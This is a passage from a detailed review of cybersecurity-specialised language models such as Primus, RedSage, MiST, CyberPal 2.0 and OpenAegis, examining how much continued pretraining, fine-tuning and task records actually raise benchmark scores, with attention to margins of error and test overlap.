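Subtracting the error shrinks the denominator, which inflates the percentage. It also makes the severity test account for half of the gain. If the error is first converted to a score between 0 and 1 (one minus a tenth of the error), the same results give a relative improvement of 4.6%.

The individual tests show what changed. All scores are percentages except the severity error, and CISSP is a professional security certification.

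| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With curated text | With web text | With both | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | 59.1 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 67.8 | +8.7 points |
| Identifying attack techniques (F1) | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.1 | 31.4 | +4.2 points |
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 64.2 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.8 | +2.6 points |
| CISSP | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 | +1.6 points |
| CyberMetric | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | +1.0 points |
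| SecEval | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.1 | +0.4 points |
| Average of these six | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 62.5 | +3.1 points |
| Severity error (lower is better) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.09 | −0.18 |

The average gain is about 3 points, and nearly half of that comes from root-cause mapping. The test on attack techniques has only 60 questions, so its 4.2-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) misreads the headline figure as a gain of "+15.88pp" (percentage points), which is about five times the real average. Trend Micro's own figures also depend on which tests are included in the aggregate. For the merged model, Trend Micro's model card, *Primus*, lists an improvement of 14.84%, while Yu and colleagues give 5.4% because the aggregate in their paper also includes a test of general conversation. The hosting page *trend-cybertron/Llama-Primus-Nemotron-70B-Instruct*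 (2025) lists an 18.18% aggregate improvement for a larger successor trained on over 10 billion security tokens. That figure also can't be compared with other results until it is converted to percentage points.

In an experiment that comes close to holding the fine-tuning constant, Yu and colleagues at Trend Micro fine-tuned both the plain Llama and the merged Primus model on the same worked solutions to security problems. Llama then scored 75.8% on CISSP and Primus scored 77.8%. The advertised "10% gain" is the 7.1-point difference between Primus's score and the 70.7% that Llama scored before any of this training and without writing out its reasoning. The test seems to have around 500 questions, judging by the smallest steps between scores, so the 2-point difference between the two fine-tuned models is well within the margin of error.

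### The retest of Primus

Suryanto and colleagues ran Llama-Primus-Base and its parent on nine sets of security questions. The mean score rose 3.2 points, from 68.52% to 71.69%, which is close to Trend Micro's result, but the gains were on different tests. SecEval rose by 25.8 points, although Trend Micro had measured a change of 0.4. KCV, a set of true-or-false questions about vulnerability records, fell by 17.8 points. Swings that large probably come from how the models format their answers, since the retest gave them no worked examples and Llama-Primus-Base had partly lost its ability to follow instructions.

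The merged model, which follows instructions better, shows neither swing. Its mean is 71.23%, 2.7 points above Llama's. Both Primus models gained 10.2 points on root-cause mapping, the only large gain that appears in every test of Primus. Foundation-Sec-8B gained about as much on the same task.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks using ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that Primus scores are unusually sensitive to the testing procedure. On RedSage-Bench, Llama-Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when its output only had to begin with that answer. On SECURE, the benchmark that includes KCV, the merged model scored 48 points below comparable models because it wrote explanations and the scoring program took the first option letter in them as its answer.

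On the 10,000 offensive-skills questions in RedSage-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.90% and Llama-Primus-Base scored 80.87%, a difference of three questions. The unpaired margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. The merged model scored 79.31%, a drop of 1.6 points, which is outside that margin. However, this is weak evidence that the merged model lost knowledge, because Suryanto and colleagues measured its score on the whole benchmark at 74.8%, about 5 points lower than Berriche and colleagues did. There is no sign in either model that training on Primus raised offensive knowledge.

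### What went into RedSage

RedSage's developers also filtered FineWeb, using a version with 17.2 trillion tokens. Their classifier marked 89.8 billion of these as security text, nearly six times what Trend Micro's cut-off had let through. They mixed in general educational text as replay and removed duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens. They had divided the text by date into 20 parts and, to limit the cost, trained on only the newest five, which held 11.7 billion tokens. Because of the replay, some of this text is not about security.

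The curated part of RedSage's corpus is larger than usually described. RedSage-Seed, the collection behind the team's benchmark, has 0.15 billion tokens, but the same training stage also used 0.70 billion tokens from other trusted sources, which the team calls a "dump". Computing tutorials and internet standards make up about three-quarters of the dump. It also includes 60 million tokens from the National Vulnerability Database, a public US government catalogue, and 68 million from Primus-Seed, so the two teams' corpora overlap.

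Suryanto and colleagues describe the curated-only model in their ablation as trained on "Seed only", so it is unclear whether that model was also trained on the dump. It probably was, because its score on root-cause mapping (78.6%) is close to that of the full model (78.4%), which was trained on the dump.

### The ablation by corpus

All the models in this comparison are base models tested in the same way. The parent's score is a percentage and the other columns show the change in points.

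| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base | With web text | With curated text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | 63.50 | +4.10 | +15.10 | +14.90 |
| KCV | 75.05 | +6.29 | +10.42 | +12.15 |
| MMLU, computer security | 83.00 | +3.00 | +5.00 | +4.00 |
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 68.80 | −0.40 | +2.00 | +2.24 |
| CyberMetric | 92.00 | +1.80 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| SECURE, weakness types | 92.70 | +0.63 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
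| SecEval | 75.60 | +0.50 | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| SECURE, attack techniques | 93.81 | −0.09 | +0.47 | +0.19 |
| SecBench, English part | 82.84 | +0.78 | −1.23 | −1.08 |
| Mean | 80.81 | +1.85 | +3.64 | +3.75 |

The mean rises to 82.66% with web text, 84.45% with curated text and 84.56% with both. The curated set, at most 0.85 billion tokens, seems to have raised the mean about twice as much as the 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web pages. Adding the web pages to the curated set raised it by only another 0.11 percentage points.

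But root-cause mapping and KCV account for 94% of the curated-text model's lead over the web-text model. Averaged over the other seven tests, the two models differ by 0.14 points. The 4.1-point difference on KCV is also within the margin of error, because that test has fewer than 500 questions. The 11-point lead on root-cause mapping is larger than that test's margin of about 4 points.

KCV is a doubtful measure of new knowledge. Qwen3-8B, the ordinary fine-tuned model with no added security training, scores 87.4% on it, slightly more than any version of RedSage. The base model's gain may therefore come mostly from getting better at the question format.

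The other tests barely separate the two corpora, which is unsurprising. Berriche and colleagues compared ten models' scores on 23 security tasks and found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variation. Most of these tests seem to measure general ability, which a small amount of extra training hardly changes.

### Better text, or text closer to the questions

The curated set may lead because its text is accurate, well organised and free of the noise that gets through a web filter. Mayoral-Vilches describes how Salahuddin and colleagues trained a model on a curated corpus of only 126 million words, and it outperformed specialist models trained on roughly 20 times as much text. This seems to support the explanation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of text quality. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the base models used for most security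 models.

RedSage's curated model trails the web-text model on CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval and the weakness-type questions, though mostly by tiny amounts. This suggests that better text is not the main reason for RedSage's result, because if it were, the curated model should lead on most tests.

The other explanation is that the curated text resembles the test questions more closely. In root-cause mapping, the answer is a weakness type. The National Vulnerability Database assigns weakness types to the vulnerabilities it lists, according to *Current Challenges of Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Identification Using Public Enumerations* (2022). RedSage's dump contains 194,134 records from this database. If those records still include the weakness types, training on them was close to practising the test task.

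Training data that resembles a test can raise scores even in ordinary pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with over 500 models, in which researchers chose pretraining documents that resembled benchmark examples. Models trained on these documents needed about half as much computation to match models trained on a strong standard corpus.

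A smaller experiment by Suryanto and colleagues comes close to testing the second explanation. They adapted the larger Qwen3-32B using RedSage-Seed and half of their fine-tuning conversations, but left out the dump, which contains the vulnerability database. The model's score on root-cause mapping rose by only 0.5 points, from 65.6% to 66.1%. The fine-tuned 8B model, which was trained on the dump, scored 22.7 points above Qwen3-8B on the same task. The two runs also differ in other ways, including that the team trained only about 1% of the larger model's parameters. Still, we would expect this result if the database records produced most of the 8B model's gain.

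Primus gives more mixed evidence. Its web text added an average of 2.4 points on the six tests, while its curated text added 1.0. The web corpus was about 14 times as large as the curated one in both projects. Web text's larger gain in Primus is hard to explain if curated text is simply better. But the second explanation has a problem too, because half of Primus-Seed consists of vulnerability records and it raised root-cause mapping by only 1.9 points. Those records may lack the answers. An entry in the basic public list of vulnerabilities has an identifier, a description and links, and the National Vulnerability Database adds the weakness type. Yu and colleagues don't specify which fields their records contain. The parent models also differ. Qwen may already have been trained on more of the public web than Llama, leaving RedSage's web text with less to add.

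On balance, the training data's closeness to the test explains the RedSage result better than the data's quality does. The gain may still reflect real learning, since a model that has read many labelled vulnerabilities may have learned to classify new ones, and Foundation-Sec-8B kept most of its lead on newer entries. But RedSage's developers report no check on newer entries, and they screened only their fine-tuning data for overlap with test questions, so some of the 15-point gain could come from memorised answers.

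### Offensive skills

The offensive questions in RedSage-Bench should favour models trained on the curated text, RedSage-Seed, because the questions come from it. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.23% on them. Continued pretraining raised the score to 88.81% with web text, 88.82% with curated text and 88.72% with both. The 0.49-point gain from using both is within the unpaired margin of about 0.9 points. Curated text helped no more than web text, which suggests that the base model already knew most of the answers. On questions about security frameworks, the model trained on both gained 3.00 points, twice the margin for those questions, so the training did teach it more about the field's reference catalogues.

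These results measure recall. Berriche and colleagues classified over 95% of the questions in RedSage-Bench as tests of knowledge rather than analysis, even though a third of them are labeled "skills".

After fine-tuning, the measured gap on the offensive questions grows from 0.49 to 2.90 points, with RedSage's instruction-tuned version scoring 89.06% and Qwen3-8B scoring 86.16%. This gap combines the effects of every training stage of both models. Most of the increase comes from Qwen3-8B scoring 2.07 points lower than its own base model, while RedSage gained 0.34 points during fine-tuning. The split is approximate because changes in prompting and scoring can also shift these numbers. The developers report no run with the fine-tuning alone, which would show what the security text contributed.

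The test of written answers also suggests that RedSage's gains came from something other than the security corpus. On 240 open-ended questions, the final version of RedSage gave correct answers about 7 points more often than Qwen3-8B. But the version before it, which had already been through all of the security training, was about level with Qwen3-8B, and the only step between the two versions was preference training on general data. With so few questions, the 7-point difference could also be due to chance.

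For someone choosing a model to download, Qwen3-32B may be a more relevant comparison. It is a general model four times as large as RedSage, with no added security training. It scores 89.00% on the offensive questions, practically the same as RedSage's best result.

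## MiST, a test of continued pretraining against fine-tuning alone

Neither Cisco nor RedSage's developers reported how their parent models score after the same fine-tuning without the security corpus, and Trend Micro came close to such a test on only one exam. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 13 security tests in *MiST*. MiST is a pair of security models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which the company Dream made from Alibaba's Qwen3 and described in September 2026. Before its final training stage, the 8B version scores an average of 13.8 points higher than Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning accounts for about 9 of those points and the extra pretraining for 4.8, though the fine-tuning figure is much less certain.

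### From 65 million tokens to nearly a billion

Foundation-Sec and Primus were trained mostly on web pages in their original wording. MiST started with an expert-vetted seed corpus of only 64.7 million tokens, made up of security reports, public catalogues and defensive guidance. A general language model then rewrote the documents in several ways, including textbook-style explanations, paraphrases, and short questions with answers. The same model graded the results, and the team discarded the weak ones. This left 936 million tokens, more than 14 times the size of the seed corpus.

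Earlier research had found that a model learns a fact better when the training text states it in many wordings. Ovadia and colleagues used a form of continued pretraining on rewritten text, which they call mid-training, and mixed in 40 million tokens of general instructions as replay.

Fine-tuning then used 1.55 billion tokens of examples. Most were general, but 352 million tokens were security conversations that the language model had written from the same seed corpus. A last stage on general preference data lowered the 8B model's average slightly, from 62.4% to 61.7%. Unless marked otherwise, the next three tables show results for MiST 8B before that last stage.

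### Splitting the 13.8 points

| Model | Starting point | Security text added | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba's own fine-tuned model | None | 48.6% |
| MiST without mid-training | Qwen3-8B-Base | 352 million tokens of conversations | 57.6% |
| MiST | Qwen3-8B-Base | The same conversations and 936 million tokens of rewritten text | 62.4% |

The total gain therefore splits as

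$$62.4 - 48.6 = (57.6 - 48.6) + (62.4 - 57.6) = 9.0 + 4.8$$

The 4.8-point difference comes from a controlled comparison, since the two models had the same parent and the same fine-tuning. If the 13 tests are treated as independent, the unpaired 95% margin on this difference is about 1.6 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. That margin does not include variation between training runs, and the team reports only one model of each kind.

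The 9.0-point difference has several possible causes. Qwen3-8B is an assistant that Alibaba had already fine-tuned on its own data, whereas both MiST models start from the base model. To test the effect of the starting point, Ovadia and colleagues also applied mid-training and fine-tuning to the assistant. It scored 60.6%, 1.8 points below the version that started from the base model. The starting point may therefore explain about 2 of the 9 points, although the team did not repeat the test without mid-training.

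The evaluators also switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The model scored 53.5% on root-cause mapping with the mode off, while Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, measured 63.3% with it on. Their prompts also differed, but 48.6% probably still understates what an ordinary user would get from Qwen3-8B.

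The 4.8 points leave out part of what security text contributed, because the model without mid-training was still fine-tuned on 352 million tokens of security conversations, all derived from the seed corpus. Mid-training might add more to a model whose fine-tuning data was entirely general, since that data would contain less of the same material. Testing this would require a fourth model, fine-tuned on the general examples alone.

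If the split is roughly right, a rule that covered only the pretraining stage would miss almost two-thirds of MiST's gain. A developer could also move specialist material from one stage to the other by rewriting documents as conversations, as Dream did with part of its material.

### Where the 4.8 points fall

The table gives all 13 results, with unpaired margins calculated from the number of questions. These margins are approximate, particularly for tasks that give partial credit. AthenaBench is a set of threat-intelligence tasks. PrimeVul consists of pairs of functions from real software, one with a vulnerability and one with it fixed.

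| Test | Questions | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning alone | With mid-training | Change from mid-training, points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying attack techniques (AthenaBench) | 500 | 9.4% | 44.5% | 60.2% | +15.7 | ±6.1 |
| Vulnerable or patched code (PrimeVul) | 435 pairs | 2.0% | 2.9% | 14.0% | +11.1 | ±3.6 |
| KCV, true or false | 466 | 84.5% | 76.6% | 85.4% | +8.8 | ±5.0 |
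| Root-cause mapping | 1,000 | 53.5% | 67.0% | 74.1% | +7.1 | ±4.0 |
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 2,500 | 58.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% | +4.8 | ±2.3 |
| PrimeVul, with written reasoning | 435 pairs | 13.0% | 14.3% | 18.0% | +3.7 | ±4.9 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 66.7% | 69.0% | 72.2% | +3.2 | ±2.7 |
| Threat-intelligence knowledge (AthenaBench) | 3,000 | 75.2% | 83.0% | 86.0% | +3.0 | ±1.8 |
| SECURE, weakness types | 964 | 87.5% | 90.4% | 92.7% | +2.3 | ±2.5 |
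| Choosing mitigations (AthenaBench) | 500 | 5.5% | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 | ±5.6 |
| Attributing attacks to groups (AthenaBench) | 100 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 23.8% | +1.8 | ±11.6 |
| SECURE, attack techniques | 1,072 | 83.8% | 92.7% | 93.7% | +1.0 | ±2.1 |
| MMLU, computer security | 100 | 78.0% | 84.3% | 82.8% | −1.5 | ±10.3 |

Identifying attack techniques and PrimeVul's direct question together account for 43% of the total gain. Scores on the other 11 tests rose by an average of 3.3 points. The loss on general computer-security questions is one or two answers out of 100, which is too small to be evidence of forgetting. MiST also averages 2 points higher than Qwen3-8B on four general tests, although its large general fine-tuning set may explain that.

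Most of the gain on KCV from mid-training makes up for a loss caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone left the score 7.9 points below Qwen3-8B's, while adding mid-training brought it within a point of Qwen3-8B's.

The PrimeVul result needs more care. A model gets credit for a pair only if it calls the first function vulnerable and the fixed version safe. Suppose that a model ignores the code and answers "vulnerable" at random with probability $p$. It then gets a pair right with probability

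$$p(1-p) \le 0.25$$

so tossing a coin scores 25%, well above MiST's 14.0%. Qwen3-8B scores only 2.0%, probably because it nearly always gives both functions the same answer. A rise to 14.0% could mean that MiST recognises more vulnerabilities, or only that its answers vary more. The number of pairs that each model gets exactly backwards would distinguish these explanations, but Ovadia and colleagues don't report it.

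### Overlap with the test questions

Ovadia and colleagues screened their data more thoroughly than RedSage's developers did. Before any rewriting, they removed the vulnerability records that CTI-Bench uses for root-cause mapping and severity rating, along with code records whose fixes appear in PrimeVul's test or validation set. They told the language model not to write multiple-choice questions, so that MiST would not gain from practice with the format. At all three stages, they deleted any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question or answer. This screening removed about 3.8% of the examples across mid-training and fine-tuning.

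The controls reduce the risk of memorised answers, but a 13-word match finds only copied text, and the method depends on rewording text. A paraphrase of a passage behind a test question would pass the filter and expose the model to the answer. This may matter most for AthenaBench, where the largest gain occurred, because the source records that the team describes removing belong to CTI-Bench and PrimeVul.

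Overlap in the fine-tuning data would affect both MiST models similarly and largely cancel out of the 4.8-point difference, but overlap in the mid-training data would not. The team acknowledges that paraphrases may have gone undetected and recommends tests built from material newer than the training data, similar to Cisco's check on newer entries.

### Rewritten text against raw text

To test whether the rewriting helped, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 2.4 billion tokens of unrewritten text, then fine-tuned it the same way as MiST. This raw corpus combined the seed documents with Primus, Yu and colleagues' open corpus. It was about two and a half times as large as MiST's mid-training corpus, yet MiST scored higher on nearly all the tests.

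Ovadia and colleagues show the raw-text model's scores only in a chart. Their main results include an otherwise unexplained model named Qwen3-8B-Primus, which averages 53.2%. The name fits the raw-text model, but the paper does not confirm that they are the same. If they are, the model scored 4.4 points lower than with fine-tuning alone, so adding specialist pretraining made it worse.

The experiment changes the mix of sources as well as the wording. The seed corpus makes up less than 3% of the raw text, whereas nearly all of MiST's mid-training text derives from it. MiST may have done better because the rewriting helped, or because Dream's chosen sources are closer to the tests than Primus's web pages are. RedSage's results pointed towards the second explanation. Training a model on the original seed documents, repeated to match the length of the rewritten corpus, would separate the two.

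The team tested the four kinds of rewriting against each other. Using only one kind gave averages between 58.7% and 60.3%, compared with 57.6% for no mid-training and 62.4% for all four. Leaving out any one kind lowered the average by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety seems to help, though a corpus with fewer kinds of rewriting is presumably also smaller, which may explain part of the loss.

In a related fine-tuning experiment, Levi and colleagues had a language model expand short security answers into explained, step-by-step ones. A 4B model averaged 68.6% on nine tests when trained on the short answers and 72.7% when trained on the expanded ones. Some of that 4.1-point gain came from web searches that gave the language model extra facts, since the average was 71.1% without them.

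### MiST as a starting point for more training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its scores at release may not be the highest it can reach. Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned MiST and Qwen on PrimeVul's training examples and measured the share of pairs each model got right. They used the final versions of the MiST models, which had already been trained on preference data.

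| Model | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | With reasoning, before | With reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| MiST 8B, final | 10.3% | 16.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 18.2% |
| MiST 32B, final | 8.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% | 21.3% |

The same training raised MiST's scores by 4 to 8 points and Qwen's by less than 2. All the scores are still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

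The team also applied reinforcement learning to the 8B models on three tasks with checkable answers: matching vulnerabilities to weakness types, rating severity, and naming the weakness in a piece of code. MiST was more accurate than Qwen3-8B at every checkpoint, and its behaviour changed less during training. Ovadia and colleagues credit mid-training for this advantage, but they compared the finished MiST with the finished Qwen3-8B, not with the version of MiST that skipped mid-training. The security conversations in MiST's fine-tuning could therefore explain some or all of the advantage.

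### CyberPal 2.0, which relies on fine-tuning

IBM developed CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models, without any continued pretraining. Levi and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 base models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on the expanded security answers. On nine tests, the fine-tuned models beat the general assistants from the same families by an average of 7.5 points at 4B, 14.4 at 8B, 12.2 at 14B and 9.5 at 20B.

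The 8B model's gain slightly exceeds MiST's 13.8 points, but the tests suit the training data. Five of the nine tests come from the same research group, and the 8B model gained an average of 16.6 points on those, against 11.7 on the other four. One test asks whether two entries in public security catalogues, such as a vulnerability and a weakness type, are related. The training data includes explanations generated from a graph of such links, and the 8B model gained 27.0 points on that test.

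The gains shrink on material further from the training data. On multiple-choice questions about attack techniques in unfamiliar threat reports, the 8B model scored 78.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 74.0%. On the threat-intelligence part of CyberSOCEval, a test of security-operations work, the 8B model got 38.6% of questions entirely right, compared with 42.9% for Qwen3-8B. When partly correct answers earned credit, the 8B model scored 7.0 points higher than Qwen3-8B.

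Levi and colleagues also tried starting from the finished Qwen3-8B instead of its base model, and the difference was much larger than in the MiST experiment. Across three tests, fine-tuning added 15.2 points to the base model and only 5.6 to the finished one. Fine-tuning can produce gains as large as those in MiST, but their size depends on the starting model as well as the security data.

A more extreme gain from fine-tuning shows how easily practice at answering questions can be mistaken for knowledge. Huang (2025), in *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge*, trained Llama 3 on four-fifths of CyberMetric's 10,000 questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 37% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the method. Yet Cisco measured 84.8% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on CyberMetric's 500-question set, with only five worked examples in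 the prompt. Much of Huang's gain therefore probably came from learning how to answer this type of question.

### A 70B model and 126 million words

MiST's developers argue that a corpus's quality matters more than its size. Salahuddin, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Less Data, More Security*, make a similar case for text that has not been rewritten. They collected 126 million words from standards, research papers and books, and used 119 million tokens of it to continue pretraining Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They report better results than Llama-Primus-Base, using about a twentieth as much data.

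| Test | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | After continued pretraining | Change, points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 70.5% | 71.8% | +1.3 | ±2.5 |
| CyberMetric, 1,000 questions | 92.6% | 93.3% | +0.7 | ±2.2 |
| SecEval | 50.8% | 86.4% | +35.6 | about ±3 |

The first two gains are within the margin of error. The third is too large to reflect new security knowledge alone, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored about 75% on SecEval before any security training, and a 70B model from the same family is unlikely to have less security knowledge. SecEval questions can have several correct options, and the 70B model probably had trouble with the answer format, which also seems to have distorted SecEval scores in the retest of Primus.

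The 70B model's size could explain most of that lead. The 8B model that Salahuddin and colleagues adapted scored lower than Llama-Primus-Base on CTI-Bench and CyberMetric, though under different prompting. It trained on about 1 million tokens and gained 1.6 points on CTI-Bench, slightly more than the 70B model gained from 119 million. If the corpus were adding knowledge, we would expect the larger amount of text to help more, although the models also differ in other ways. The team did not test fine-tuning alone and lacked the computing budget to check for forgetting.

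### Analysis tasks and offence

Most of MiST's tests concern defensive work. An analyst who identifies the technique in a report can look up how to detect it, whereas an attacker has little use for the catalogue's label. The 15.7-point gain on that task is therefore good evidence that the model is more useful to analysts, but weak evidence that it would help attackers more. PrimeVul is more relevant to offence, since attackers and defenders both look for vulnerable code. But MiST scores below chance on it, and finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

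None of the 13 tests measures offensive knowledge separately, and none requires a model to break into a practice system. Ovadia and colleagues did not use WMDP, and their preliminary safety evaluation measured the models' willingness to assist with attacks, not their skill at them. They describe their results as evidence of better knowledge and structured analysis, and did not test the models with tools or on long tasks. They acknowledge that better vulnerability analysis could make harmful use easier.

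Mayoral-Vilches argues that tests such as CyberMetric measure factual recall and reveal little about how an operator works. Mayoral-Vilches also argues that models need records of experts at work, including their failed commands and changes of plan, more than they need additional facts. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, distributes a dataset of such records to partners and selected customers, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, MiST's training text consists mainly of explanations and answers, and its results don't show that this text teaches a model to carry out an attack.

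The later training runs are the best reason for caution. If MiST also learned offensive tasks faster than Qwen, its security training would matter more than its scores at release suggest, but Ovadia and colleagues compared learning speed only on analysis tasks.

MiST's 8B version averages 62.4% on the 13 tests, compared with 58.1% for Qwen3-235B, a general open-weight model with almost 30 times as many parameters. The evaluators switched off reasoning wherever they could, and the version of Qwen3-235B they used dates from July 2025, more than a year before MiST. They did not test any newer general open-weight model or give Qwen3-8B a search tool for the seed documents.

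## OpenAegis, training on security tasks instead of security text

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, OpenAegis, on completed security tasks. (The team is based largely at Beihang University and is separate from the Cisco group whose first author is also called Yang.) Foundation-Sec, Primus and RedSage were trained mostly on documents, or on conversations written from documents, and their knowledge of offensive security barely rose. OpenAegis solves 58.1% of the tasks in the CyberGym test, 28.5 percentage points more than its parent model. That is a much larger gain than any security corpus produced on offensive questions, but CyberGym is a different kind of test.

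### Learning from completed tasks

Each task starts from a publicly recorded flaw in real software that the developers have since fixed. GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), attempted the tasks, and a program checked each result. The team then fine-tuned the parent model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, on records of the successful attempts.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the text differs from a security corpus in two ways. A vulnerability report gives the conclusion of someone's work, whereas these records also contain the steps that led there, including failed attempts and corrections. They are close to what Mayoral-Vilches wanted from human experts, except that a model produced them. An automatic check also confirms that the attempt worked, while a web filter can only assess whether a page looks relevant and well written.

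### The CyberGym result

CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. A crash unrelated to the flaw does not count. Yang and colleagues allowed one hour per task.

The test therefore measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found and described. Defenders routinely do this to confirm a bug report, and attackers need to do it too. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find unknown flaws, turn a flaw into a working attack, or move through a network.

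| Model | Parameters | Tasks solved | OpenAegis's lead, points | 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (parent) | 397 billion | 29.6% | 28.5 | ±3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% | 14.8 | ±3.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% | 6.4 | ±3.5 |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% | | |

The margins of error assume that the team ran all 1,507 tasks and that the tasks are independent. They are probably not independent, since there are about eight per project. If the true error were three times as large, as Miller found on one reading test, the margins would be a little over 10 points. The leads over Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.2 would still exceed that, but the lead over Kimi K2.7 would not.

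There are two more reasons to doubt the 6.4-point lead over Kimi K2.7. First, all the models had an hour, but OpenAegis uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token and Kimi K2.7 uses 32 billion, so on similar hardware OpenAegis can probably take more steps in that time. Second, long tasks can fill the space a model has for its working notes, and the test software then has to shorten them. OpenAegis scored between 45.6% and 58.1% depending on the shortening method, and 52.1% with the notes left whole, which is about level with Kimi K2.7. The team had also used the best-scoring method when producing the training records, so OpenAegis had already been trained to work with it.

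The comparison with Qwen 3.5 is stronger because the two models have the same size and design. It shows that the training as a whole raised the score.

### What the 28.5 points could consist of

Some of the gain may come from better working habits. OpenAegis submitted exactly one answer on 48.2% of tasks, up from 37.9% for its parent model, and five or more on 2.0%, down from 10.4%. A model that checks its work before submitting and wastes less of the hour will solve more tasks even if it knows no more about security.

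A user might have obtained part of this improvement without any training. The team wrote general guidance on how to approach such tasks and gave it to GLM-5.2 while it was producing the training records. With the guidance, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in one-hour attempts without it. OpenAegis and Qwen 3.5 were tested only without the guidance. Testing Qwen 3.5 with the guidance in its prompt would show how much of the improvement the guidance could provide without training. The comparison with retrieval serves the same purpose for models trained on documents.

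Overlap between the training and test tasks is a more serious worry. Both sets come from public records of real vulnerabilities, and Yang and colleagues report no check for overlap. MiST's developers, by contrast, removed the records behind some of their tests before training. If some CyberGym flaws were also in OpenAegis's training data, the model may have remembered their solutions. That might also help explain why OpenAegis outscored GLM-5.2, whose attempts it was trained on, although keeping only the successful attempts could have the same effect.

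It is also unclear how well the skill transfers. Mayoral-Vilches describes PIPE, a study of 16 test environments in which models fine-tuned on records of completed tasks did much worse after small changes to the interface, while models without such training stayed largely stable. OpenAegis was trained and tested under similar conditions, so its score could fall in an unfamiliar set-up.

Yang and colleagues list the available vulnerability records, the benchmark's coverage and the fixed one-hour budget as limitations. They want to cover more projects and programming languages. They also trained OpenAegis to repair flaws and answer security questions, but say they have not yet evaluated either skill as rigorously.

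### Why the gains cannot be subtracted

The table sets the OpenAegis result beside the gains from continued pretraining on offensive questions and on root-cause mapping.

| Model | Training | Test | Parent | Adapted model | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage base model | Continued pretraining | Offensive questions | 88.23% | 88.72% | +0.49 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Continued pretraining | Offensive questions | 82.78% | 83.68% | +0.90 |
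| Foundation-Sec-8B | Continued pretraining | Root-cause mapping | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 |
| RedSage base model | Continued pretraining | Root-cause mapping | 63.5% | 78.4% | +14.9 |
| OpenAegis | Fine-tuning on completed tasks | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | +28.5 |

The 28.5-point gain from training on tasks and the 0.9-point gain from training on text can't be compared directly, because a point means something different on each test. On four-option questions, guessing scores 25%, and a parent model that already scores 88% can gain at most 12 points. On CyberGym, guessing scores close to zero, and the parent could have gained up to 70 points.

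A task also has many steps, and a model usually has to get all of the essential ones right. Suppose that a task has $k$ such steps and the model succeeds at each with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability

$$P = q^k$$

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$ = 88.5%, it completes about 29.6% of tasks. Raising $q$ to 94.7% raises the completion rate to about 58.1%, so a 6-point improvement in the reliability of each step would be enough to produce the whole 28.5-point gain. This calculation ignores that a model can go back and fix mistakes in real attempts, but it shows how a task test can magnify a modest improvement. A task test can also hide improvement, because a model that learns nine of the ten steps perfectly but always fails the tenth still scores zero.

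Converting the scores to odds, $p/(1-p)$, partly corrects for the difference in room for improvement. OpenAegis has 3.3 times its parent's odds of solving a task. Foundation-Sec-8B has 1.07 times its parent's odds of answering an offensive question correctly, and 1.5 times on root-cause mapping. But doubling the odds on one test need not reflect the same increase in ability as doubling them on another. To put tests on a common scale, evaluators need to run some of the same models on several of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, does this with a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Yang and colleagues report no question-test scores for OpenAegis, so nobody can link its result to the others in this way.

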